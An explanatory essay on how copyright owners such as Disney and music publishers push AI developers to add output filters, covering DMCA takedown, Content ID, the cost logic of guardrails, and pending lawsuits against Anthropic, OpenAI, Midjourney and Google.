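# How powerful rights-holders shape what AI models refuse to do

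## What is a rights-holder, and how could one regulate a model?

In December 2025, Google's image generator, Nano Banana, still drew Disney characters on request. By February 2026, after a letter from Disney, it refused such requests, as Android Authority reported in *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation*.

Disney had sent a cease-and-desist letter, which demands that the recipient stop an alleged violation, usually under threat of a lawsuit. Such a letter has no legal force of its own, and no court had ruled on the matter and no agency had issued an order. Disney could send one because it is a rights-holder, a person or company that owns or controls a copyright, a trademark or a right in a person's likeness. Film studios, record labels, book publishers and news organisations are among the largest.

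Generative models, programs that produce text, images, sound or video from a written request (the prompt), can imitate much of what rights-holders own. Developers fit these models with guardrails, measures meant to stop certain outputs. A guardrail may be a filter, a component outside the model that blocks or alters a prompt or an output, or a refusal, in which the model itself declines the request. Developers build guardrails to block weapons instructions and abusive images, and also to keep other companies' characters, songs and articles out of outputs.

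### What the rights cover

Copyright gives authors, or the companies that buy or commission their work, control over copying, adapting and distributing that work. This control covers only the work's expression. Anyone may use its ideas, facts and methods, or borrow trivial amounts of its expression, as the law professor Matthew Sag explains in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017).

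Copyright does not protect an artistic style. Anyone may draw wide-eyed princesses in soft colours, or write about a weary detective in a corrupt city. A particular character can be protected if it is distinctive and consistent enough for an audience to recognise it outside its original story, which US courts decide case by case. A picture of a studio's best-known heroine may therefore well infringe copyright, even though a picture that only imitates the style of the studio's films might not.

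Fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses, further limits the owner's control. Courts weigh four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office sets out in *Section 512 of Title 17*: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the user took; and the effect on the work's potential market. The Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* that a commercial parody can qualify as fair use. Sag credits that ruling with emboldening television networks to rely on fair use in programmes such as *The Daily Show*, which comment on unlicensed news clips.

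Trademark law protects the names, logos and other signs that identify a product's maker, mainly against uses that would confuse buyers about who made it. Trademark protection can outlast copyright. The US copyright in *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that introduced Mickey Mouse, expired at the start of 2024, but Disney kept its trademarks in the character.

Rights in a person's likeness are also separate, and in the United States they come mostly from state law. According to the Copyright Office, someone who appears in a photograph but did not take it usually does not own the copyright, and has to rely on privacy law or the right of publicity to get the photograph removed. A realistic AI image of a film hero can involve all of these rights, since the studio may own the character and the title while the actor has a claim to the face.

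### Training and outputs

Rights-holders make two complaints about AI. One is that developers copied their works to train models, which the rights-holders argue required permission. The other is that a model produces something too close to a protected work. Disney's letter to Google made both complaints, according to Engadget's *Google pulls AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube*.

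A court could find that training was fair use and still find that a particular image the model generated infringes. Similarly, a developer with a licence to train on a film may have no licence to produce its characters. Training disputes are relevant to what models decline to do only when they change how a model behaves, for instance when a developer settles a claim by promising to filter outputs, or leaves a catalogue out of the training data so that the model never learns to imitate it.

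### When is an owner a regulator?

Private ordering means rules that private parties make through contracts, threats and company policies, where a legislature or agency might otherwise have made them. Much of it is mundane, like a shop's returns policy. An informal regulator is a party without public authority whose demands in practice set rules that others follow. Like an ordinary regulator, it must set a standard for other people's conduct, monitor whether they comply, and be able to penalize them if they don't. A newspaper critic who deplores AI drawings of cartoon characters sets a standard of sorts, but doesn't qualify because the critic has little power to penalize anyone who ignores it. An owner who sues once over a single past copy doesn't qualify either, because the owner monitors nothing afterwards.

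Rights-holders have a serious objection to being called regulators. Congress wrote the copyright statute, and an owner who invokes it is a litigant asking for what the law already grants. A landowner who puts up a sign, watches the fence and threatens to sue trespassers also meets every part of the test, yet nobody calls the landowner a regulator. On this view, the rights-holder is invoking an existing public rule, and a letter threatening to sue only saves both sides the expense of a trial.

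The landowner example shows that the test alone cannot settle the question. The most important further consideration is whether the demand goes beyond the right. An owner who gets a developer to block close copies is enforcing copyright. But if the block also catches parodies, a general style or every mention of a character's name, it imposes a rule on users that is not in any statute.

It also matters whether anyone could realistically challenge the demand in court, because a rule that nobody can afford to challenge has the same effect whether or not it is lawful. A third consideration is who the demand affects. Unlike the landowner's sign, which keeps out trespassers, a filter applies to every user of the model, including people whose use the law permits. If other developers adopt the same block without receiving a letter, the demand has begun to work as an industry standard.

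These facts can support different conclusions about the same letter. A letter can be plain enforcement for near-exact copies and informal regulation for everything else the filter catches.

### Notice and takedown

Online services faced a version of this problem a generation earlier. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 512 of the act created safe harbours, which limit the damages an online service can owe when its users infringe copyright. To qualify, a service must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Services that host or link to material must also operate a notice-and-takedown system, which the Copyright Office describes in five steps.

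1. The rights-holder sends the service a takedown notice. The notice identifies the work and the infringing material, and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use.
2. The service acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it.
3. The service promptly tells the user who posted it.
4. The user may send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, gives the user's name and address, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court.
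5. The service restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the rights-holder has filed a court action against the user.

The law does not require a service to comply with a notice, but a service that ignores one gives up the safe harbour and risks liability in court. The service also does not have to look for infringement, because section 512 expressly does not make the safe harbours conditional on monitoring.

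The arrangement rewards speed. Sag describes platforms as publishing whatever users post and removing whatever owners report, with little thought for the merits in either case. During the 2008 presidential election, YouTube took down several of John McCain's campaign advertisements over doubtful copyright claims. The campaign had a strong fair use argument for its snippets of debate footage but nowhere to make it, so it waited ten days for the videos to return. Few users send counter-notices, which require them to give up their anonymity.

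Owners, for their part, complained about scale. There were about 2.4 million websites in 1998 and nearly a billion by 2014, and an owner who got one copy removed could find another user posting it the next day. Some scholars sided with the owners. Sag cites a proposal by Lital Helman and Gideon Parchomovsky to reserve the safe harbours for platforms that use the best filtering technology available. Platforms fought off attempts to add a filtering duty to the US safe harbours.

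### Content ID and "DMCA-plus"

Owners got filtering anyway. In March 2007 the media company Viacom filed a $1 billion lawsuit against YouTube, which Google had bought the year before. YouTube later developed Content ID, an automated system that finds copyrighted material in users' videos. Sag thinks the lawsuit probably prompted this, and he counts the system as a victory for Viacom even though the courts never accepted Viacom's reading of the safe harbours. Justin Hughes, another law professor, suggested to Sag that Google instead acted because it wanted to sell targeted advertising, and a company that tracks who watches what can hardly deny knowing what is on its site. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much each motive mattered.

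To use Content ID, an approved owner gives YouTube reference copies of its films or recordings, and software converts each one into a digital fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the sound or picture. YouTube scans every new upload for matches and can recognise partial and poor-quality copies. When it finds a match, it carries out the instruction the owner chose in advance. YouTube's *How Content ID works* lists the options: block the video, run advertisements on it (sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader), or leave it up and track its viewing figures. Owners can choose different options for different countries.

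An uploader who objects can file a dispute, which goes to the claimant. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or file a formal copyright removal request. The uploader may be able to appeal a reinstated claim, and the claimant then has seven days to respond, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. A claimant who rejects the appeal can file a removal request, and if the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives the uploader's channel a "copyright strike". The statutory procedure, which includes a counter-notice and a route to court, applies only once the claimant files a removal request.

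Very few Content ID claims reach a judge. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which draws on YouTube's own transparency report, says that 4,454 rights-holders used the system that year. They accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of the claims and won roughly two-thirds of those disputes. In 10,698 cases the uploader persisted until the owner had to sue or give way, and owners sued in fewer than 1% of them, or about a hundred cases at most. The figures don't show whether the dispute rate is low because most claims are sound or because most uploaders don't think a fight is worth the trouble.

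Owners use the system mainly to earn money from videos rather than to suppress them. They chose to take advertising revenue on more than 90% of claims in 2025, and by the end of 2024 they had received over $12 billion through it. As a result, many videos that a takedown notice would have removed have stayed up. But YouTube admits only owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that users frequently upload, and 7,626 had access in 2025, while 295,531 rights-holders filed removal requests through the ordinary web form.

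US law required none of this. In response to a lawsuit from the composer Maria Schneider, YouTube and Google (2020) told the court that YouTube had gone "far above and beyond its legal obligations" to help copyright owners. Section 512 supports that claim because it imposes no duty to monitor, though a defendant has reason to describe itself that way.

The legal scholar Annemarie Bridy calls this kind of enforcement "DMCA-plus" in *Copyright's Digital Deputies*. The term covers services that do more than their safe harbour requires, such as YouTube. It also covers businesses that fall outside the safe harbours and are not liable for their customers' infringements, but cooperate with owners anyway. Bridy calls the regime "nominally voluntary" and worries that users and website operators are not represented when companies and owners negotiate which content to remove and which sites to block.

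Sag attributes the "plus" to the legal setting, because the software may be identical. A studio can use matching software to find targets for ordinary takedown notices, and the people it accuses keep their statutory rights. Under Content ID, the same match can block a video without a takedown notice, so uploaders get the protections Congress required only if YouTube and the owners choose to offer them.

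Content ID also easily passes the three-part test. Owners set the policy, the software monitors every upload, and the uploader loses the video or its revenue. The owners' objection still has some merit, because most claims presumably rest on a real copyright, but it is weaker than in the landowner's case because the uploader is penalized before any court hearing, and one almost never follows.

### Removing an item and preventing a class

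A takedown removes something that already exists. Engadget reported that Google removed dozens of AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube in December 2025, within days of a letter from Disney. Anyone with a copy of one of those videos could compare it with the original film and argue about whether it was parody. That comparison isn't possible when an image generator refuses a prompt, because no image is produced. The refusal covers every image the prompt might have produced, for every user, whether the person wanted a counterfeit T-shirt design or a cartoon mocking the company.

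Content ID lies between the two. It can act before anyone has watched a video, but it still compares a finished upload with a specific reference file. A filter on prompts can check only the user's words. Bridy and Keller (2017) argued in *Section 512 Study*, their comments to the Copyright Office, that no algorithm could do the contextual and legal analysis that fair use requires, and that even a complete copy of a work can be lawful in some settings. One of them had worked for Google, which had an interest in the question, and software has improved greatly since then. But better software can't remove all of the difficulty, because whether an image is lawful can depend on what the user does with it afterwards. A drawing of a character might be fair use in a critical review but an infringement on a lunchbox, and the filter has to decide before the user has made either one.

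Section 512 lets people file a counter-notice when a service takes down their material, but it gives users no equivalent when a model declines their prompt.

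## Why do AI companies comply before a court has ruled?

A company can lose money on a lawsuit even if it expects to win, and adding a guardrail is often cheaper. Google could have ignored Disney's letter about Nano Banana and waited for a lawsuit, which it might have won, but the case might have taken years.

### The compliance inequality

A company that cares only about its profits will add a guardrail when

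G + U < (D₀ − D₁) + (L₀ − L₁) + (B₀ − B₁)

The left side is the guardrail's cost, and the right side is the savings from it. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the same amount without and with the guardrail, respectively.

- G is the cost of building and running the guardrail.
- U is the revenue lost when users leave or pay less because the model refuses more.
- D is the damages the company can expect to pay.
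- L is the legal costs it can expect, including lawyers, expert witnesses and the work of handing over evidence.
- B is the value of the business deals it can expect to lose.

Expected damages are D = p × n × a, where p is the chance that a court finds infringement, n is the number of infringed works and a is the average award per work.

The right side includes only the liability that a guardrail would remove. If a company downloaded pirated books, it may owe damages for the downloads whether or not its model ever quotes them, and an output filter doesn't reduce those damages.

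U includes users' losses only when they cost the company revenue. A user who is refused a lawful parody but keeps subscribing adds nothing to U. A guardrail can therefore be profitable for the company even when users lose more from it than the company saves.

Companies don't publish their estimates of p, so the inequality explains their choices better than it predicts them. The award per work is easier to determine.

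### What a work is worth in court

US law lets a copyright owner seek statutory damages, which a court may award without proof of actual loss. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. Owners generally qualify only if they registered the work before the infringement began, as large publishers routinely do.

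Two lawsuits against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how quickly these sums grow. Three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, filed the first in 2023. They say that Anthropic copied the lyrics of 499 songs to train Claude and that Claude then reproduced them on request, according to *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), an entry on PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases.

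The second suit, filed in January 2026, covers 20,517 works and also names two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. It alleges that they used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to take books of lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries (PayAuthors, *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic*, 2026).

| Award per work | First suit (499 songs) | Second suit (20,517 works) |
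|---|---|---|
| $750 (statutory minimum) | $374,250 | $15.4 million |
| About $3,000 (*Bartz* settlement) | $1.5 million | $62 million |
| $30,000 (maximum without wilfulness) | $15 million | $616 million |
| About $100,000 (*Cox* jury award) | $50 million | $2.05 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilfulness) | $75 million | $3.08 billion |

The *Bartz* figure comes from a class action by book authors against Anthropic, which settled for $1.5 billion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) connects that sum to claims about downloads from pirate libraries. The settlement covered roughly 480,000 books, so Anthropic paid a little over $3,000 for each. That is four times the statutory minimum but only about 2% of the maximum, which would have come to $72 billion for all the books.

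Juries can award much more than that. In 2019, one ordered Cox, an internet provider, to pay $1 billion, or almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 works, according to Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court later threw out the award.

The gap between the rows helps explain why a letter with no legal force can change a company's behaviour. Before the letter, the company might plausibly say it didn't know its model was copying a particular character. That is much harder to say afterwards, so if the copying continues, the owner has a better argument that it is wilful. A finding of wilfulness makes the ceiling per work five times as high. The letter doesn't guarantee that finding, because the company can still answer that it believed in good faith that its use was fair.

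Suppose, with invented figures, that a lyrics filter would cut the chance of losing over the 499 songs from 30% to 10%. That would reduce expected damages by about $75,000 at the minimum award, $3 million at $30,000 per song, and $15 million at the maximum. If the filter costs $1 million in engineering and lost subscriptions, it is worth building in all but the first case. It can also cover other publishers' songs at little extra cost, which reduces the risk from owners who haven't yet contacted the company.

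Statutory damages also give companies a reason to filter broadly, because a court makes one award per work, however many copies the infringer made. A company whose filter stops 95% of requests for a song can still face an award if one copy gets through. Blocking every request that mentions the title is cruder but safer for the company.

### The price of defending a case

The first music publishers' suit had more than 870 docket entries by September 2026, almost three years after it began, and the judge had not decided the main question. A US court can order the loser of a copyright case to pay the winner's lawyers, but it doesn't have to.

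Defendants must also give the other side access to their records. In September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between several film studios and Midjourney, an image generator they are suing. The agreement requires Midjourney to copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Midjourney has to do this even if it eventually wins the case.

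A guardrail reduces L mainly by preventing a suit or narrowing what the two sides have to argue. It can't undo costs like these once a suit is under way.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to comply. A studio has little reason to license its characters to a company whose model already generates them without a license. Business customers also worry about lawsuits over what they publish. When Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims, it required them to use the product's built-in filters. The filters are part of what such a company sells, so it can justify them even when the legal threat is weak.

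### Who makes the copy?

All of this assumes that the developer is legally responsible for what its model produces. That responsibility can be direct liability, for the developer's own infringement, or secondary liability, for infringement by someone else.

Direct infringement doesn't require intent to infringe, but most US courts require "volition", meaning that the defendant's own conduct caused the copy. A shop that lets customers use its photocopier doesn't usually make the copies itself. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a cable company that stored recordings on its own servers, and held that the subscribers who pressed "record" had made the copies.

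Anthropic made this kind of argument in April 2026, when it asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule in its favour in the first suit without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), it argued that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer. It added that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs in dispute. An owner can't infringe its own copyright, so tests like these may show what a model can produce without showing that any customer prompted it to do so.

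The publishers replied in August that Anthropic's guardrails prove its control over Claude's output, and therefore its volition, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). By this reasoning, Anthropic is responsible when Claude recites a song because it can prevent Claude from doing so.

That argument is probably too broad, because if courts accepted it in full, every guardrail would be evidence against the company that built it. YouTube screens every upload with Content ID, for example, but that doesn't make YouTube the uploader.

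The publishers have a stronger argument based on how a model works. Someone using a photocopier brings the book, but someone using Claude may type only a song's title and receive lyrics supplied by Anthropic's system. The cable company in the 2008 case also supplied the programmes, but it had a licence to transmit them.

The stakes are high because the publishers dropped their secondary liability claims the night before Anthropic filed its brief. If Lee decides that users make the copies, the publishers could still pursue Anthropic for training on the lyrics, but they would have little basis left for claims over its outputs.

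### Cox v. Sony

The publishers dropped those claims less than four weeks after the Supreme Court made one form of secondary liability much harder to prove. *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* concerned an internet provider with millions of customers. A monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of apparent infringement through its subscribers' connections. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but the music companies argued it should have done more.

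Their claim was for contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. The appeals court had held that a provider was liable if it supplied a service knowing that customers would use it to infringe. The Supreme Court reversed on 25 March 2026. According to Stanford's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, since internet access has many lawful uses. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the majority's reasoning, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

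The *Cox* ruling soon affected AI cases. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein had let news publishers pursue contributory infringement claims against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, partly because they had supplied hundreds of pages of examples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025). After *Cox*, the publishers dropped their claim that OpenAI had materially contributed to its users' infringement. Stein permanently dismissed the claim in the summer of 2026 and refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

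Midjourney wants the same result. In July 2026 it asked the court to reject the studios' contributory claim, arguing that there was no evidence it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios replied that their complaints contain many allegations of intent and that the motion ignores vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to stop. The Supreme Court did not rule on vicarious liability in *Cox*.

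No ruling on Midjourney's motion had appeared by early December 2026. *Cox* clearly helps Midjourney against the claim that it kept serving users it knew were infringing. It helps much less if the studios can show that the company encouraged those users to infringe, because inducement remains unlawful. A court considering a motion like this must also take the studios' factual allegations as true.

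In May 2026, two months after *Cox*, a federal judge in California found that Disney and other studios had plausibly alleged both direct and secondary infringement by MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the video generator Hailuo AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reported that the studios had accused MiniMax of marketing Hailuo as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". Nobody had accused Cox, which sold internet access, of advertising piracy.

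Even if Midjourney won completely on contributory liability, it would still face the direct infringement claim, which *Cox* did not address. Unlike an internet provider, which carries data that other people create, an image generator makes the picture itself.

### Should a weaker threat mean a weaker guardrail?

If expected damages fall, some guardrails would cost more than they save. *Cox* probably has a modest effect on most large developers, since they still face direct claims and want licences. It could matter more for companies that host other people's models and can more credibly call themselves neutral providers.

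Removing a filter could also create a new legal risk. In *MGM v. Grokster*, the 2005 file-sharing case that established the inducement rule, the Supreme Court treated the lack of any filtering as one sign that the defendants wanted infringement, but said this would not be enough without other evidence of intent. If a developer switched off a working filter and then advertised its model's skill with famous characters, a plaintiff could cite both the missing filter and the advertising as evidence of intent.

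Lower legal exposure doesn't necessarily justify weaker guardrails, because legal exposure is a poor measure of harm. Statutory damages don't require proof of loss, and secondary liability depends on what the developer intended, but neither rule changes how a songwriter is affected when a model outputs complete lyrics. Filters for close copies are still worth keeping after *Cox*, because a user who publishes a near-exact copy may be infringing even if the developer isn't liable, and an owner can't realistically sue thousands of users one at a time.

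The argument doesn't extend to the parodies and commentary that those filters also catch. When a company has less reason to fear a large award, it also has less excuse for blocking lawful requests. The sensible response is to narrow the guardrail until it blocks little besides infringement. Under the inequality, companies have only a weak incentive to do this, because building a more precise filter raises G, and users who quietly put up with refusals don't add to U.

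### Guardrails as evidence of fair use

Filtering outputs also helps developers defend the way they trained their models. Fair use depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, so a developer that copies a million books for training has a better case if its model never reproduces them than if the model recites chapters on request.

In *Bartz*, for example, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. Alsup noted that Anthropic had added software to stop infringing text from reaching users, and that the plaintiffs would have had a different case if such text had reached them.

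Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors over AI training. The plaintiffs' own expert could not get Meta's models to produce more than about 50 words from their books. But Chhabria warned that training would not be fair use in many circumstances, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). His main concern was that a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals without closely copying them.

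The US Copyright Office took a similar view in its May 2025 report on AI training. It concluded that copying entire works counts less heavily against a developer that effectively prevents its model from reproducing them. It also thought that competing AI output could harm the market for the originals. The report doesn't bind any court, but it gives developers reason to think that a guardrail may protect the training itself. That protection would lower p in the inequality for every work in the training data, including works no user ever asks for.

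Both sides in the first music publishers' suit now cite Claude's guardrails in their arguments. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic argues that its purpose in training Claude can't have been to reproduce lyrics, because the lyrics are free online and guardrails block Claude from reproducing them. Anthropic cites an expert who calls the current guardrails "extremely effective". The publishers say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, and that Claude's earlier outputs reveal why Anthropic copied the lyrics. They argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were different because the authors in those cases showed no infringing output.

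Anthropic says it has long had guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. A filter that predates the complaint is better evidence of the company's original purpose than one added afterward, though a later filter still limits further harm. The timing also helps show whether the lawsuit changed the model. The publishers quote Amodei as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is illegal, which suggests that a sense of legal duty, as well as cost, may drive some filtering.

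Guardrails have already made it harder for other owners to sue. BMG, another music publisher, sued Anthropic, citing six examples of infringing output. Anthropic replied that all six came from tests that the first suit's investigator described in 2023, and that BMG itself says later models have stronger guardrails. Anthropic has asked Lee to dismiss BMG's claim over the outputs of models released since then, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), but not its claim over training.

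Filtering out copied text doesn't address the publishers' argument that AI-generated works compete with theirs. EconoTimes reported that at a hearing in October 2026, the publishers' lawyer said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude. If courts accept the publishers' view, developers could reduce their risk only by limiting songwriting in general, which would restrict far more than the publishers' rights cover.

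A guardrail helps a developer's fair-use defence, but a court might also treat it as proof of control, so for now developers have to weigh that benefit against the risk when deciding whether to filter. Anthropic has kept and strengthened its guardrails despite the risk. This is limited evidence of what the company prefers, because a court-approved agreement with the publishers also commits it to maintaining the guardrails.

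### Where the cases stand

*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) listed 138 US suits by 29 August 2026. That number overstates how many copyright owners are suing developers, because the list includes shareholder suits, suits against pirate libraries and cases that have already ended. Even so, most large developers have been sued, and few of the cases have produced a decision on fair use.

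In February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair-use defence of a company that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. The tool did not generate text, so the decision may not carry over to chatbots. The case was still listed as on appeal to the Third Circuit in late August 2026.

According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), Stein ruled in New York in December 2025 that claims against OpenAI over infringing ChatGPT outputs could go forward, but that ignoring a website's instructions to crawlers does not amount to breaking a digital lock. Neither that ruling nor his later one on contributory infringement claims decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use.

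Developers have won some relief from another kind of claim, that they removed copyright management information such as an author's name. US law sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so 10,000 outputs would cost at least $25 million if each counted as one. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected such a claim in *Doe v. GitHub*, treating a model's outputs as new works from which nobody had removed anything. Anthropic now cites the decision against BMG and the first group of publishers, which both accuse the company of removing such information.

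Lee heard the fair-use arguments in the first music publishers' suit on 21 October 2026. She appeared open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But at a second hearing nine days later, she called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled by early December.

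On 4 November, a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei in the second suit but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The dismissal probably does not end the $3 billion threat. Anthropic had asked the court to dismiss only the claims about Claude's outputs and copyright management information, not the claim about torrenting, as PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) explains.

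Anthropic argued that the publishers had not given one example of Claude's outputs reproducing any of the 20,517 works. Effective guardrails make such examples harder to find, but they don't affect liability for the downloads, which account for most of what Anthropic stands to lose in that suit.

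## What did demands and lawsuits change in deployed models?

Several image and video generators changed within days or weeks of a complaint, while the first music publishers' suit has run for three years without a ruling on its main question. Companies seldom explain what they changed or why, so most of the evidence comes from their announcements and from journalists who tested what the models would still produce.

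### Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. OpenAI chose an opt-out policy for characters, so users could depict a character until its owner objected. An opt-in policy would have required the owner's agreement first.

Some rights-holders knew about the policy before the launch. Lee and Masunaga report in *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights* that OpenAI executives told some studios and talent agencies to name the characters they wanted to keep out of Sora. Two unnamed sources also told the reporters that actors would appear in Sora unless they opted out. OpenAI disputes this and says it always intended to let public figures control their likenesses.

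Disney reportedly opted out of Sora 2, according to TheWrap's *MPA Calls on OpenAI to Take ‘Immediate and Decisive Action’*. The talent agency WME told OpenAI that all its clients were opting out, according to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*. *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* (Field, 2025) describes clips from the first few days that showed SpongeBob as a Nazi, Pikachu as a criminal, and Rick and Morty philosophising about Sora. None of these characters belongs to Disney, which is consistent with its reported opt-out.

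On Friday 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights-holders "more granular control over generation of characters" in *Sora update #1*, similar to the opt-in rule that Sora already applied to people's likenesses. Rights-holders could decide how users depicted their characters, "including not at all". Altman also proposed sharing revenue with those who took part, and warned that some unwanted clips would still get through.

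The Motion Picture Association, the trade group for the major US studios, responded on Monday 6 October. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), its chairman, Charles Rivkin, acknowledged OpenAI's promise but said that OpenAI, not rights-holders, was responsible for preventing infringement. OpenAI's reversal therefore came before the association's statement, although Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* presents them in the opposite order. The US actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies added criticism later that week.

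About a week after the launch, users were complaining that new blocks stopped them from making clips of their favourite characters. One wrote on Reddit that playing with copyrighted material had been "the only reason this app was so fun", Gizmodo reported. OpenAI said it had guardrails to block well-known characters and reviewers who removed clips that broke the new policy.

Owners thought opt-in only restored the rule copyright law had always set. Ray Seilie, an entertainment litigator, told Lee and Masunaga that an owner doesn't have to tell other people to stop using its work. That is a good argument against infringing clips, but a clip of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform might be a parody that fair use permits, and under an opt-in policy the owner can forbid it without showing that it infringes.

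Altman did not mention in his post how OpenAI had trained the model. It was also unclear whether the promised controls covered every way of using it. On the day of the association's statement, OpenAI released a preview of Sora 2 that outside developers could build into their own products. Reporters asked Altman what safeguards that version would have, and he gave no specific answer, according to Field.

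In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the Sora app, citing its need to focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the two companies also ended a partnership in which Disney had agreed to license characters to OpenAI. Disney said it respected the decision and appreciated the "constructive collaboration", according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). The shutdown is therefore poor evidence of rights-holders' power, since Disney, the best-known of them, had become OpenAI's partner.

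### Disney's letters to Character.AI and Google

Character.AI hosts chatbots that users design, many of which imitate fictional characters. After Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025, Character.AI removed chatbots based on Disney characters. This resembled an ordinary takedown because it removed content from the site, but the language model behind the chatbots could presumably still imitate the same characters.

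In a December 2025 letter, Disney demanded that Google stop copying and distributing its characters, adopt measures to ensure "no further outputs" that infringed, say which Disney works it had used for training, and stop training on them. The letter covered the Gemini assistant and the image and video generators Nano Banana, Imagen and Veo, according to TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement*. Disney said it had raised its concerns for months while Google refused to adopt safeguards that Google's competitors already used.

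Publicly, Google said only that it would "continue to engage" with Disney and that it already offered copyright controls, including YouTube's Content ID and Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites keep their pages out of AI training. Neither control stops Nano Banana from drawing a character when a user asks for one.

Google removed the offending YouTube videos within days but took about two months to change its image generator. Android Authority could still generate images of Disney characters on 13 and 23 December. Deadline, a film industry news site, also obtained high-quality images of Yoda, Iron Man, Elsa and Winnie-the-Pooh before Google blocked them. By February, Gemini was declining such requests "due to concerns from third-party content providers".

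Gemini's block on Disney characters had gaps. Haughton, in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, found that Gemini refused to draw Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana but still produced images of Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck at Disney's theme parks. The earliest versions of Mickey and Minnie are free to use in the United States, but Donald, who first appeared in 1934, is still under copyright, so expired copyright can't explain the gaps.

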